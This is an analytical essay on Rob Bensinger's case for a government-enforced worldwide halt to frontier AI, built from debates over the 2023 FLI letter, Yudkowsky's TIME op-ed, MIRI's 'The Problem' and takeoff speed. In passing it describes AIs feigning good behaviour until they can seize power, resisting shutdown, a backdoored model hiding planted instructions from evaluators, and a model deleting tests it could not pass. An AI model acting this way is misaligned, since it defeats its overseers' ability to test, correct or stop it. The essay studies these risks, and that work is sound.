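# Rob Bensinger's case for halting frontier AI development

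## Bensinger and the two calls to stop AI in March 2023

Rob Bensinger works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI systems smarter than humans. Since 2023 he has argued publicly for a worldwide, government-enforced halt to work toward such systems. Some of his earliest statements on this are comments he wrote in spring 2023 about an opinion piece by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder.

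MIRI's staff page *Rob Bensinger* gives 2013 as the year he joined and describes his work as communicating the institute's research and strategy. In 2026 he still listed himself as "Communications @ MIRI" on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. He says there that, unless he indicates otherwise, his posts and comments give his own views and not necessarily his employer's, "though we agree about an awful lot." His forum comments are therefore evidence of his own views, but only indirect evidence of MIRI's or Yudkowsky's. He also posts on the institute's behalf, as he did with its end-of-year update for 2024.

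Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, and the work of building more capable ones. Developers train and run these systems on compute clusters, which are large groups of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition, but Bensinger usually uses the term for AI that can do science and engineering at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend.

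In a voluntary pause, companies choose to stop training, usually for a fixed time and with no outside enforcement. A halt is an indefinite, worldwide stop to progress toward smarter-than-human AI, enforced by governments. Critics of pauses often point to overhang, the hardware or methods that build up during a pause and could cause a sudden jump when it ends. Critics of an enforced halt worry about breakout, in which a party to the agreement secretly or suddenly resumes the forbidden work to gain a decisive lead.

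### The Future of Life Institute's letter

On 29 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter to "all AI labs". The signatories wanted the labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released earlier that month. They included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. Stein-Perlman (2023) copied the text to the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, in *FLI open letter*.

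The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause that covered all the key actors. If the labs could not arrange one quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research. They said they did not want to stop AI development in general.

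In the discussion under Stein-Perlman's post, a user called aqwalnut found the six-month pause arbitrary and complained that nobody had explained which dangers a successor to GPT-4 would bring. Peter McCluskey guessed that six months was about as long as the leading companies might be willing to comply. Others defended the letter for its effect on the Overton window, the range of policies that people consider acceptable to discuss. Chris Leong thought it would open that window and that waiting for a perfectly timed letter would be a mistake. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that concerns about fake signatures had interrupted the signing. Bensinger did not comment in Stein-Perlman's thread, and his remarks from those weeks concern the second text.

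### Yudkowsky's op-ed in TIME

Yudkowsky published his answer to the letter in TIME on the same day. He thought a six-month moratorium was better than none and respected the people who had signed, but he declined to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He was concerned about what happens once AI becomes smarter than humans, and he expected that building such a system under present conditions would kill everyone on Earth.

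He objected to a six-month pause partly because he thought it was too short. The field had taken more than sixty years to reach the capabilities of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman intelligence safe, in the sense of merely not killing everyone, could well take half as long. That would be about thirty years, or about sixty times the minimum pause the signatories had requested. He also did not think the industry could stop itself. Many researchers expect a catastrophe, he wrote, but each believes that others would carry on without them, so they all continue. He called this a collective action problem and wanted the rest of humanity to help solve it.

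The moratorium he proposed on large training runs was indefinite and worldwide, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He could imagine exempting AI trained solely on problems in biology, without text from the internet, but would drop the exception if it complicated matters at all. Governments would shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and quickly make multinational agreements to keep the work from moving abroad. They would also set a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train a system, and lower it over the years as training methods improve. Otherwise, a new method that needs half the computation for the same result would let developers get as far as if the ceiling had doubled.

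The passage on enforcement drew most of the attention. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence services found a country outside the agreement building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He also wanted diplomats to state openly that preventing extinction by AI was a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange. He wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

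The computer scientist Scott Aaronson disagreed with Yudkowsky but found his position more coherent than the letter. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Aaronson wrote that Yudkowsky's conclusions followed from his premises. He was more confused by the letter's signatories, especially those who kept belittling what GPT models could do while asking for a pause in their development.

### The two clarifying notes

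Over the next two days Yudkowsky answered his critics on Twitter. On 30 March he responded to the charge that he had called for violence. He argued that all law rests on force, since people who defy it go to jail and people who try to escape from jail may be shot. An effective treaty may likewise mean sanctions or war. He had spelled out these possible consequences so that honest opponents could argue that the policy was not worth them. He nevertheless distinguished lawful force from unlawful force. For instance, he considers local rules against new building wrong but does not endorse shooting a city councillor who enforces them.

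That distinction is easier to apply inside a country than between countries. Devin Kalish, a forum user who thought the proposal broadly acceptable, asked how many states would have to sign, and what share of the world's population they would have to represent, before their threats against the other states became lawful. Kalish also asked whether NATO would have any authority to threaten China if it alone adopted the treaty. Yudkowsky had not specified this, and Kalish wished critics would focus on it.

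In the note of 31 March, Yudkowsky denied having suggested nuclear strikes on countries that refuse to sign. He meant that the allies should be ready to destroy a dangerous datacenter by conventional means, even if it belonged to a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate. The risk of nuclear exchange would come from the other side's response, and he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He wanted the allies to announce their intention well in advance, because a government that expected them to back down might build the datacenter and find out too late that they would not.

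In the same note, Bensinger conceded that a declared intent to strike a non-signatory would be extraordinary, because most international agreements bind only the states that sign them. As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. Another forum user, Jason, had already pointed out that in this case a nuclear power attacked a non-nuclear one. The precedent therefore does not cover the situation that Yudkowsky's critics feared most. Bensinger also conceded that he did not expect governments to adopt the policy, which he described as a last resort that humanity probably did not have.

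Bensinger reposted the full op-ed on the Effective Altruism Forum with both notes attached, explaining that the TIME version was paywalled in some countries and full of advertisements. On 10 April he directed readers of the earlier discussion to the repost.

### Bensinger's comments on the op-ed

That earlier discussion had begun on the evening of 29 March, when a forum user, jacquesthibs (2023), posted extracts from the op-ed in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. jacquesthibs doubted that the proposal would work and feared that it would cost AI safety researchers their credibility. David Mathers worried instead about naive utilitarianism, which uses quick calculations of expected value to justify drastic acts. He wrote that it was time to take rejecting it seriously, now that a prominent figure was calling for governments to commit to pre-emptive strikes.

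Bensinger replied on 30 March, agreeing with the warning and endorsing the op-ed. He called the policy proposal "a good one that makes a lot of sense". He added that the world plausibly needs "international treaties with teeth", but that this did not justify other ideas that merely sound as extreme. So from the start he supported coercion by states under a treaty and distinguished it from drastic private action.

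Mathers answered that attacking countries that never signed goes well beyond enforcing a treaty, and that "with teeth" was a vague way of describing war. Daniel Eth said that a state that stayed outside the Biological Weapons Convention and flagrantly built biological weapons might also face retaliation, perhaps military. He thought smaller countries might give way, and that governments would try diplomacy and sanctions first. Bensinger backed Eth. He thought that, given the belief that AGI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, Yudkowsky's proposal was unusual only in being frank about what treating AGI like nuclear proliferation would look like. Mathers had the better of this exchange, since Yudkowsky himself, in a note of 31 March, called a declared intent to strike non-signatories extraordinary and defended it by the size of the danger.

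Bensinger also corrected a misreading that was spreading in the thread. Eth had written that enforcement might plausibly include nuclear weapons, and Bensinger replied that he could not see where Yudkowsky had said so. Eth later retracted the remark. But Bensinger's reading was a little too mild. He took the mention of nuclear war as highlighting the scale of the danger from AI, whereas Yudkowsky made it part of the policy by writing in his note that the allies should carry out the strike even under a nuclear threat.

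A user called justsaying thought the plan, despite its risk, was consistent for someone who, like Yudkowsky, puts the chance of doom above 99 percent, but "absolutely insane" for someone who, like justsaying, puts it below 20 percent. Bensinger thought an estimate of 20 percent probably didn't justify calling the plan insane, because even a 15 percent risk of extinction from AGI should make people drastically more afraid of AGI than of nuclear war.

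The comparison of the two dangers' sizes is fair, but whether to bomb a datacenter depends on how much of the AI risk the policy would remove and how much nuclear risk it would add. If the policy removed a third of a 15 percent AI risk, for example, it would reduce that risk by five percentage points, and the added risk of nuclear war would have to be weighed against those five points rather than all fifteen. justsaying asked Bensinger for both quantities, using a strike on a Chinese datacenter as the test case, but Bensinger did not answer in the thread.

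Bensinger's weakest claim there was about AI developers. TeddyW, who worked in the field, rejected Yudkowsky's picture of researchers who press on while expecting to kill everyone, and wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe the prediction. Bensinger accepted that TeddyW spoke honestly for himself and many others. But he said he knew from experience that many people in machine learning do think AGI is likely to kill everyone and work on advancing it anyway. When TeddyW asked what experience he meant, another user, Linch, answered. Linch did not think he had met anyone working on AGI who put the chance of doom above 50 percent, though he often talked to people at OpenAI or DeepMind who put it between 0.1 and 10 percent, which is well short of "likely". Linch argued that the gap makes little moral difference, because even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone is far more than anyone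 should accept.

According to Bensinger's summary of the op-ed in another forum comment, humanity would probably still be in enormous danger even if governments did everything it proposed, but there would be "a non-tiny probability of things going well", perhaps even a double-digit one. On his reading, Yudkowsky thought governments were unlikely to act but still wanted a desperate effort to persuade them, because he saw no alternative that was much more hopeful. Bensinger also mentioned other long shots that competent people could pursue at the same time, such as ambitious attempts to solve alignment, so that at least one might succeed.

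Another user had taken Yudkowsky to believe that humanity is almost certainly lost whatever it does, which would make further effort pointless. Bensinger replied that neither he nor Yudkowsky believed this. He thought humanity was almost certainly "screwed" on its current course but could still escape if it got its act together "in a massive way". In his view, it was not doing this but should try.

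## Why he thinks development must stop

Between 2023 and 2025, Bensinger repeatedly set out his argument that humanity is heading for disaster. In April 2023, shortly after the TIME op-ed, he listed ten reasons for his pessimism in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. MIRI also carried the list on its website, but he wrote it to summarise his own reasons. When the philosopher David Chalmers asked for an explicit argument with premises and a conclusion, Bensinger replied in May with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. He published it without waiting for colleagues to endorse it, and warned that people who expect ruin mostly do so because of many lines of evidence, not a neat deduction.

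The third text, MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), gives the institute's position. Bensinger was its main author, Mitchell Howe contributed throughout, and Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares reviewed it. Put together, the three texts make an argument in four steps:

1. AGI may come soon, and AI would far outperform humans soon afterwards. Bensinger argues for this in the first and fifth of his ten reasons.
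2. Current methods cannot reliably give such a system the goals its developers intend, and developers get no second attempt once a failure would be fatal. Most of the ten reasons concern the methods, and *The Problem* adds the point about a second attempt.
3. The technology spreads, so one reckless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe. This comes from his answer to Chalmers.
4. Survival therefore takes far more time than the present course allows. Bensinger and Howe draw this conclusion in *The Problem*.

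### How soon and how fast

In April 2023 Bensinger wrote that "STEM-level" AGI, named for its ability in science and engineering, was probably not 50 or 150 years away and "could well be 5 years or 15". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected superintelligence soon and wanted the United States to build it first. In his 2024 *Response to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, Bensinger agreed that superintelligence looked 5 or 15 years off rather than more than 50. He considers new technology very hard to time, however. MIRI's writers said in 2025 that they could not comfortably rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and that they would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

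Even if AGI were 50 years away, Bensinger would still call it the largest single risk humanity faces, because the minimum necessary alignment work could easily take longer than that. If he learned it was 200 years away, he would be "outright optimistic".

The time between AGI and catastrophe matters more to his argument. He told Chalmers that humanity would very likely destroy itself within five years of inventing STEM-level AGI, and plausibly within three months or a year. He dates the invention from when a developer correctly recognises that it can build a working system within a year. If people had decades instead of months or years, they could try approaches, learn from failures and pass laws.

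He expects the change to be fast because human scientists are nowhere near the limit of what is possible. Evolution never selected brains for science, and people can barely multiply two longer numbers in their heads. Engineers can optimise an AI for such work directly and run it on more hardware. His example is the board game Go, where programs went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest in about a year. He adds that any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical skill, would be enough for AI to surpass humans, so it would stay near human level for long only if it had none of them. This last argument supports the claim that AI will surpass humans better than the claim that it will do so quickly, since each advantage could grow gradually.

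### Goals and the first critical try

Bensinger asks readers to imagine a plan picked at random from all the plans that would succeed at some extremely hard task, such as inventing a fast computer simulation of a whole human brain. He thinks carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. A plan is more likely to succeed if it includes gathering resources and removing threats, and humans both use resources and could build a rival AI. Researchers call such steps convergent instrumental strategies because they help with almost any goal. Bensinger does not attribute the danger to AI becoming conscious or hostile.

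He thinks machine learning is on course to produce systems closer to these random plans than to well-meaning human scientists, though he grants in a footnote that neither comparison is a good approximation. Training searches for whatever internal machinery yields the desired behaviour. Developers can reward the behaviour, but they cannot choose the machinery or check which goal it serves. Commenters on his post disputed what follows from training's known tendency to favour simple solutions. One argued that the relevant simplicity lies in an AI's models of the world, and that this affects how humanlike its thinking becomes. The thought experiment therefore makes it plausible that powerful plans are dangerous by default, but it does not show how often training will produce dangerous ones.

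In *The Problem*, Bensinger and Howe compare AI training to evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but humans acquired drives that used to go along with it, such as a taste for sugar and fat. Those drives stopped leading people to good nutrition once they could invent junk food. Bensinger and Howe expect training to leave AI systems with similar stand-ins for their developers' goals, which would diverge from those goals as the systems grow more capable. They call the task of getting any chosen goal into a system inner alignment, and consider it more fundamental than outer alignment, the task of choosing the right goal.

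They also expect capable systems to pursue their goals stubbornly, because long and difficult tasks require it. The chess program Stockfish changes its tactics when an opponent blocks them, but it never stops playing to win. An equally persistent AI acting in the physical world would treat a person who tried to switch it off or change its goal as another obstacle.

Bensinger and Howe argue that developers can't rely on testing to find such faults, because a system with the wrong goals has every reason to behave well until it can seize power. Tests on systems too weak to do so are therefore a poor guide to systems that can. In their view, developers would have to solve many problems "on the first critical try". They cite an experiment that Anthropic researchers published in January 2024, in which a model trained with secret instructions kept them hidden during evaluations. Because the researchers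 had planted the instructions, the experiment shows that deception can survive testing, but not that ordinary training produces it. OpenAI provided more direct support in July 2023, when it acknowledged that its alignment techniques depended on human supervision and would not scale to superintelligence. Ten months later it disbanded the team it had set up to find better ones.

### One company out of fifty

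Bensinger thinks that even if some developers were careful, others would not be. He told Chalmers that if a few early developers can build dangerous AGI, many will soon be able to, and some of them will build it. As evidence, he pointed out that other groups took less than ten years to match GPT-3 or ChatGPT. He allowed that governments could prevent this by enforcing a global ban, or that the first developer could use its own AGI to stop everyone else from building dangerous systems. He and his colleagues call the second option a pivotal act, and he thinks doing it safely would require alignment breakthroughs that have not been made.

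Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, thought this argument was almost more sociology than computer science. He read MIRI as assuming that people will react too late and fail to coordinate, and that governments will be feckless. Bensinger disagreed in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* (2023). He said his argument needs strong claims about AI but only weak ones about society, such as the claim that if fifty random large AI companies could use dangerous AGI, at least one would.

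The example is sound, but it depends heavily on there being fifty companies. If each company independently had a 5 percent chance of using the system, the chance of at least one using it would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. With five companies, it would be about 23 percent. The claim about human behaviour is modest only if the technology has already spread widely, and how widely it spreads depends on costs, secrecy and regulation as well as the nature of AI.

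Stefan Schubert, another critic, noted that nine of Bensinger's ten reasons concern AI and only one concerns the response to it. He thought this was suitable for a warning but not for a prediction, because nobody should be very confident of ruin if it depends on how society responds and nobody knows how it will respond. Bensinger agreed that this uncertainty is one of the largest reasons he still has hope. But he thought the response required is so large and so unlike anything civilisation has done that one can doubt it will happen even without predicting any details. He wrote that a panic might lead to bans that delay superintelligence by five or even twenty years, but that he would "still very much expect catastrophe" if it came in 2055 instead of 2035.

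That reply depends on his case that alignment is extremely hard. If twenty more years of research would probably solve it, an ordinary political panic could be enough to save everyone, and predictions about society would matter a great deal. The reply also shows how much time he has in mind, and *The Problem* gives a similar timescale. It says alignment could easily take "multiple generations of researchers", so progress toward superintelligence should stop until it can be made safe.

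The same text reports that MIRI's research leadership would put the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments make no aggressive policy response in the near term. This is not Bensinger's personal estimate; in his own April 2023 list, he called the situation extremely dire but not hopeless, and gave no percentage.

### The dispute over a slower transition

Many people who take the danger seriously reject the 90 percent figure because they expect a slower takeoff (the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence), which they think would leave time to learn from weaker systems. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, made this argument in the comments on MIRI's text.

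Greenblatt first objected to the text's claim that AI vastly outstrips any human at a task as soon as it can do it at all, or very soon afterwards. He thought this was false for chess, Go, essays and code. A commenter defending the text conceded that the claim was hyperbolic, and estimated that Go programs took about eight years to get from playing at all to far surpassing every human, and chess programs about forty.

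The correction matters because a few years with human-level AI would change what people could do. Critics in the thread argued that such systems would make the danger obvious to everyone, and that researchers could study misalignment in them, use them for alignment research, and use them to guard against stronger systems. One critic thought that three years with such systems would cut the chance of a takeover to about a third, though someone making this argument in the thread still put the chance of a takeover at 35 percent. A MIRI employee who had helped edit the text replied that the authors had little room in a short introduction and doubted that the extra years would change the outcome. Shlegeris answered that they should say so, since many thoughtful readers disagree with MIRI on this point.

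Yudkowsky compared AI to a dragon that a city raises from infancy. However slowly the dragon grows, it will one day be able to burn the city down, and everything its keepers learned while it was small must still hold on that day. Shlegeris accepted that some risk always remains in the transition to AI that dangerous, but he saw no reason to think that the lessons would probably fail. AI systems might start plotting long before they could win, which would let researchers test remedies on them. Or they might start only long after they had surpassed humans, and until then researchers would have very capable help.

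Yudkowsky answered with invented numbers. In his example, 24 things change between the safe stage and the deadly one. Researchers notice twelve of them early and correctly imagine six more, which leaves six surprises. If those surprises cause a third of the safety measures to fail, everyone dies. Another commenter objected that good safety measures back each other up, so two thirds of them could be enough. For example, if several monitors watch an AI for dangerous plans, one that works may be enough. Yudkowsky's conclusion follows only if each measure guards against a different danger, or if a capable system can defeat the measures together.

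The thread also includes some evidence about 2025 models. Yudkowsky pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was deleting tests it could not pass instead of fixing the code. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the task. A commenter replied that reward hacking seemed to have declined even as models became more capable, citing user reports and Anthropic's measurements for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. This counts against the idea that every gain in capability makes alignment worse, but it does not settle the dispute about the dragon, since none of those models could have taken over. Shlegeris himself expected AI companies to be "wildly more reckless" than the careful process he was defending.

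### The exchange with William MacAskill

The same disagreement returned when Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. *IABIED Book Review* quotes its thesis in full, which is that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone will die. William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, found the arguments weaker than he had expected. He thinks the book skips the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, when humans could align a system slightly weaker than AGI, use it to help align AGI, and continue step by step to more capable systems.

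In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expected perhaps a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can do much of the work of human researchers. MacAskill's best guess is that fully automating AI research would bring three to five years of AI progress within one year, and he gives a much larger jump a 10 to 20 percent probability. So he accepts most of Bensinger's premise about speed, but he rejects the claim that developers cannot learn enough as AI becomes more capable.

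Bensinger replied that a gradual takeoff is like driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. He wrote that a general who receives one new soldier a day will eventually have an army big enough for a coup, and that his good conduct before then is poor evidence of what he will do with it. Bensinger also doubted that AI assistants would help much, because those too weak to be dangerous would probably be stumped or confidently wrong, and those strong enough to solve the problem might have their own reasons not to help. He denied that the book depends on a sudden jump, since its disaster story has AI stalling for a while at around human level. Clara Collier, who had reviewed the book, withdrew her most extreme wording in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), but maintained that the story makes sense only if the first AGI differs radically from earlier systems.

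In replying to MacAskill's review, Bensinger wrongly took him to be more or less calling on governments to sit back and to be against monitoring computing power. Shlegeris and others told Bensinger he had misread the review, and he admitted he had been overconfident, though he also thought MacAskill had played down his worries. MacAskill then confirmed that he supports such monitoring and wants the option to slow AI down later. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 1 to 10 percent and favours many technical and political measures at once. He asked how anyone could be so sure that all this work, including work done with AI help, would be insufficient. Bensinger's scenarios for AI assistants make failure plausible, but they do not rule out systems that are both useful and safe, so they do not justify the near-certainty in the book's title.

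### The case for a halt at a lower probability

Bensinger thinks the case for stopping does not depend on that near-certainty. If a plane had a one in ten chance of crashing, he wrote to MacAskill, you would stop your family from boarding. He later told Shlegeris that he cared far more about agreement on monitoring, and on a halt being good in principle, than about whether the risk is 20 to 50 percent or much higher. Shlegeris agreed that such weaker claims matter most for decisions, so he regretted that the book centred on the strongest one.

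Others think that whether to halt depends on how large the risk is. A commenter on Bensinger's 2024 reply to Aschenbrenner wrote that pushing for a global stop looks like the bigger gamble if the risk is 5 percent, and racing ahead looks like the bigger gamble if it is 90 percent. MacAskill pointed out that someone could consistently put the risk at 10 percent and still believe that only a global moratorium would reduce it, but he knew of nobody who held that view. He leaned toward thinking that slightly faster development now would be mildly good, partly because society would wake up to AI earlier.

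The reason for a low estimate of the risk matters as much as the estimate. Two people might both put the risk at 10 percent. One expects that further research and regulation could reduce it to 3 percent without a halt, so a halt could remove at most three more points. The other thinks only a halt would help, so it could remove up to ten. Both have good reason to want governments to be able to stop AI development if the evidence worsens. Only the second has a strong reason to stop it now and indefinitely, and that reason comes from Bensinger's premise that developers cannot learn to align AI while developing it.

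## Voluntary pauses and an enforced international halt

Bensinger supports almost any measure that would slow progress toward smarter-than-human AI, but he considers only an indefinite, worldwide government ban on frontier AI development a workable path to survival. A single company that stops building more capable systems at least avoids causing the catastrophe itself. If the leading companies agreed to stop for a fixed time, as the signatories of the FLI letter wanted, governments would have longer to act. Governments could also confine frontier AI development to a few monitored compute clusters, which would let them shut it down later.

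### The reply to David Manheim

Bensinger explained his view of voluntary pauses most fully in September 2023, when the Effective Altruism Forum held a week of debate about pausing AI. David Manheim, a policy researcher, had called for a pause based on an agreement among countries and international corporations. But he saw no concrete proposal he could support yet, because there were no clear criteria, no consent from the parties and no reasonable way to monitor them. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), Bensinger agreed that large training runs should be paused and that governments had a central role. He was much less demanding about the details, and wrote that it would take "a pretty unusual proposal" for him to prefer the status quo, as long as the proposal really paused progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

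Manheim argued that a promise to stop by a single company or country would not be credible without assurances. He also suspected that companies might use a six-month pause as cover for continuing their work and only delaying releases. Bensinger was less cynical. Scientists had restricted their own research before, as biologists did around the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, and he did not think this had led to widespread deception. A clear public lie about a pause would also require many people to keep a secret. If DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, said in enough concrete detail that it had suspended frontier AI development, he could easily become 75 percent confident that this was true, though its word alone might not get him to 95 percent.

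A developer's promise to pause is useful even if it deserves only 75 percent confidence, but depending on several such promises is dangerous. If five developers each made one, and the outcomes were independent, the chance that all five would stop is about 24 percent. Bensinger thought it obvious that someone would pursue the research in secret, and wrote that relying purely on organisations' word would eventually "get us killed". He still called a voluntary moratorium "an obviously good idea", because a suspension by the industry's leaders could give the world years to set up an enforced global pause. He thought even a few months might be decisive, but only if the world used them for that purpose.

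Manheim also warned that a unilateral pause gives an advantage to the least responsible developers. Bensinger replied that, to a first approximation, this does not matter. He argued that a careful company might avoid destroying the world with its own AGI, but could not safely use that AGI to stop others from building theirs. It would help the world no more than by shutting down, which he called "a fool-proof way to not destroy the world yourself." This argument depends on his premise that nobody is on course to solve alignment in time. If a careful developer had even a modest chance of aligning its system and using it to protect everyone else, a pause that let a reckless rival overtake it would have a real downside.

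The two men also disagreed about whether to support policies that few others back. Bensinger thought that waiting for others to support a policy first stops good ideas from spreading and keeps the Overton window from shifting. He advised people to say what they actually believe, rank the policies they would accept, including unrealistic ones, and discuss compromises afterwards. In his view, any policy that prevents extinction will have to be "pretty extreme and novel", so people who consider only what is obviously feasible today are "preemptively choosing death".

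### The two-step proposal

In a June 2024 reply to Aschenbrenner's case for racing, Bensinger called on the US government to lead an international alliance to prohibit the development of smarter-than-human AI until humanity is "in a radically different position". He found it absurd to let any private company or nation impose a risk of extinction on the world.

He expected that some parties would not yet accept the need for an immediate ban. In that case, he wanted governments to restrict frontier AI development to a limited number of compute clusters and forbid catastrophically dangerous uses under a uniform monitoring regime. The same rules would apply to every country that signed, without exemptions. Ordinary users might lose little at first. He suggested that anyone might still rent chips in one of the clusters, set up a free model and fine-tune it (adapt it with further training).

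Bensinger wanted the clusters so that governments could shut down AI development worldwide once enough of them recognised that continuing would be self-destructive. A government that decides to stop must first find the chips, which is far easier if they are in a few known places that inspectors already visit. He did not intend the clusters for a joint international project to build AGI.

Until that decision, however, development would continue inside the clusters, so everyone's safety would depend on the monitors recognising a dangerous training run in advance. Bensinger had told Manheim that this is very hard. As algorithms become more efficient, a limit on computing power that is very likely safe today could plausibly be unsafe tomorrow. He therefore wanted governments to keep the option of later banning systems on the scale of GPT-4. Some people at Conjecture, an AI safety company, had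 argued for withdrawing GPT-4 itself. Bensinger did not make this a priority, but he thought a generally well-run world would at least seriously consider it.

One reader of the 2024 proposal asked for a plan that could appeal to both the United States and China. Such a plan would have to specify who ran the international institutions, who paid for them and what happened when the two countries disagreed. Bensinger's outline is two short paragraphs long and doesn't specify any of this.

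### What a halt is for and when it could end

Bensinger thinks alignment researchers need much more time than governments need to agree on a halt. He told Manheim that researchers have little notion of how to make smarter-than-human systems reliable or safe. They need "far, far more time", he said, to begin building up their field and to develop less opaque approaches to AI than current ones. He had in mind a "global multi-decade pause" that governments would enforce.

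A halt of this kind would last until people know enough, however long that takes. In 2024 Bensinger wrote that superintelligence could someday become more than a doomsday device, and that this looks realistic if it is 50 or 150 years away and people fundamentally know what they are doing technically. But he proposed no test for that knowledge and named nobody to judge it. Since he and Howe do not trust tests on weaker systems, any judge would need a theory that explains why a stronger system will be safe.

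They would also have to decide what researchers may do in the meantime. Manheim assumed that a ban would not restrict safety research unless it involved building dangerous systems. Bensinger expected that successful alignment research would eventually also produce significant insights into making AI more capable. He favoured pursuing the most promising alignment projects for now, but did not want to permanently exempt all such research, so a halt could restrict some of the work meant to make lifting it possible.

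The same issue came up on LessWrong after MIRI stopped supporting agent foundations, its theoretical research on the nature of rational agents. A user asked why MIRI would not sponsor work on the problems that a pause is meant to allow time for. Bensinger answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more, but that its main focus was to make a halt more likely and to improve the world's general understanding of the situation. The user replied that a year's delay achieves little if nobody does useful alignment research during it. This is a fair criticism of a short delay, unless governments use the year to arrange a longer one. MIRI could leave the research to others during a halt of several decades, but somebody would still have to do it.

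### The overhang objection

In the comments on Bensinger's reply, Manheim wrote that he did not understand how a pause of six months or two years would help unless doom was closer than that. He expected companies to spend the pause improving their methods and then to combine the improvements in larger models as soon as it ended. He worried even more about the build-up of hardware. If companies were confident that a pause would last only six months, they would keep building infrastructure and preparing data. They would have less reason to do so if a regulator might refuse to permit the next training run, because they could lose their investment. His objection applies mainly to pauses with a known end, and he added that if Bensinger meant an indefinite moratorium, they agreed.

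*We're not ready* also warns that campaigning for a pause now might lead to only a partial one. Some countries might ban the work, and many researchers would then move to countries that had not. Or governments might temporarily ban large training runs but let companies keep improving algorithms, refining existing models and adding hardware.

Bensinger replied that if smarter-than-human AI is three years away, humanity is almost certainly dead whether progress is smooth or sudden, because three years is not enough to solve alignment. A sudden jump after the pause would make an already hopeless plan slightly worse, but the pause would slightly improve the chances of a global halt, which he thought might work. Even if a two-year pause delayed AI by only six months, governments would have six more months to step in. A first pause would also make it easier to propose a more ambitious one.

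Manheim answered with an example. Suppose people have a 50 percent chance of controlling AI if they get three years without a pause, but only 10 percent if a two-year pause is followed by 18 months of faster progress. The pause then delays the critical moment by six months but lowers the chance of success by 40 percentage points. He could see why someone 99.95 percent sure of doom might accept this to get six more months, but not how anyone could be that sure. He also considered the 50 percent gamble unacceptable, and thought even a 0.05 percent risk of doom was reason enough to insist on outside checks.

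He also doubted that governments would use the extra time. While progress is paused, fewer alarming new systems appear, so governments see less evidence that they should do more. If they then let the pause expire and capabilities jump, their response may come too late, because governments without a plan usually take years to react.

The dispute turns on how likely a pause is to lead to something lasting and on how good the chances are without one. A simple calculation shows how the two are connected. It is an illustration, and apart from Manheim's 50 and 10 percent its numbers come from neither man. Let q be the chance that a pause leads to a lasting halt, s the chance of survival under that halt, and p1 the chance of survival if the pause lapses. Let p0 be the chance of survival with no pause, including the possibility that governments impose a halt anyway. The pause is the better choice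 if

qs + (1 − q)p1 > p0,

which, as long as s is greater than p1, is the same as q > (p0 − p1) / (s − p1).

With Manheim's figures, p0 is 0.5 and p1 is 0.1. If s is 0.6, q must exceed 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8, so someone with these beliefs should reject a pause unless it is very likely to become a lasting halt. For a pessimist whose p0 is 0.05, p1 is 0.03 and s is 0.3, the threshold falls to 0.02 / 0.27, or about 0.07. The pessimist should accept a pause with only a 10% chance of leading to a halt, even though a lapsed pause makes things worse here too.

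Bensinger can therefore concede that overhang is real and still support short pauses, as long as he is right about alignment. Someone who puts the chances without a pause at 50% has good reason to reject short pauses. Greater optimism about the halt weakens that reason but doesn't remove it, since q must still exceed 0.5 even with s at 0.9. Yet s is higher than p0 in all of these cases, so everyone would choose a lasting halt if it were certain to follow. This fits the thread, where Manheim opposed short pauses but favoured an indefinite moratorium under a global regime.

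### Company pauses and commitments in 2026

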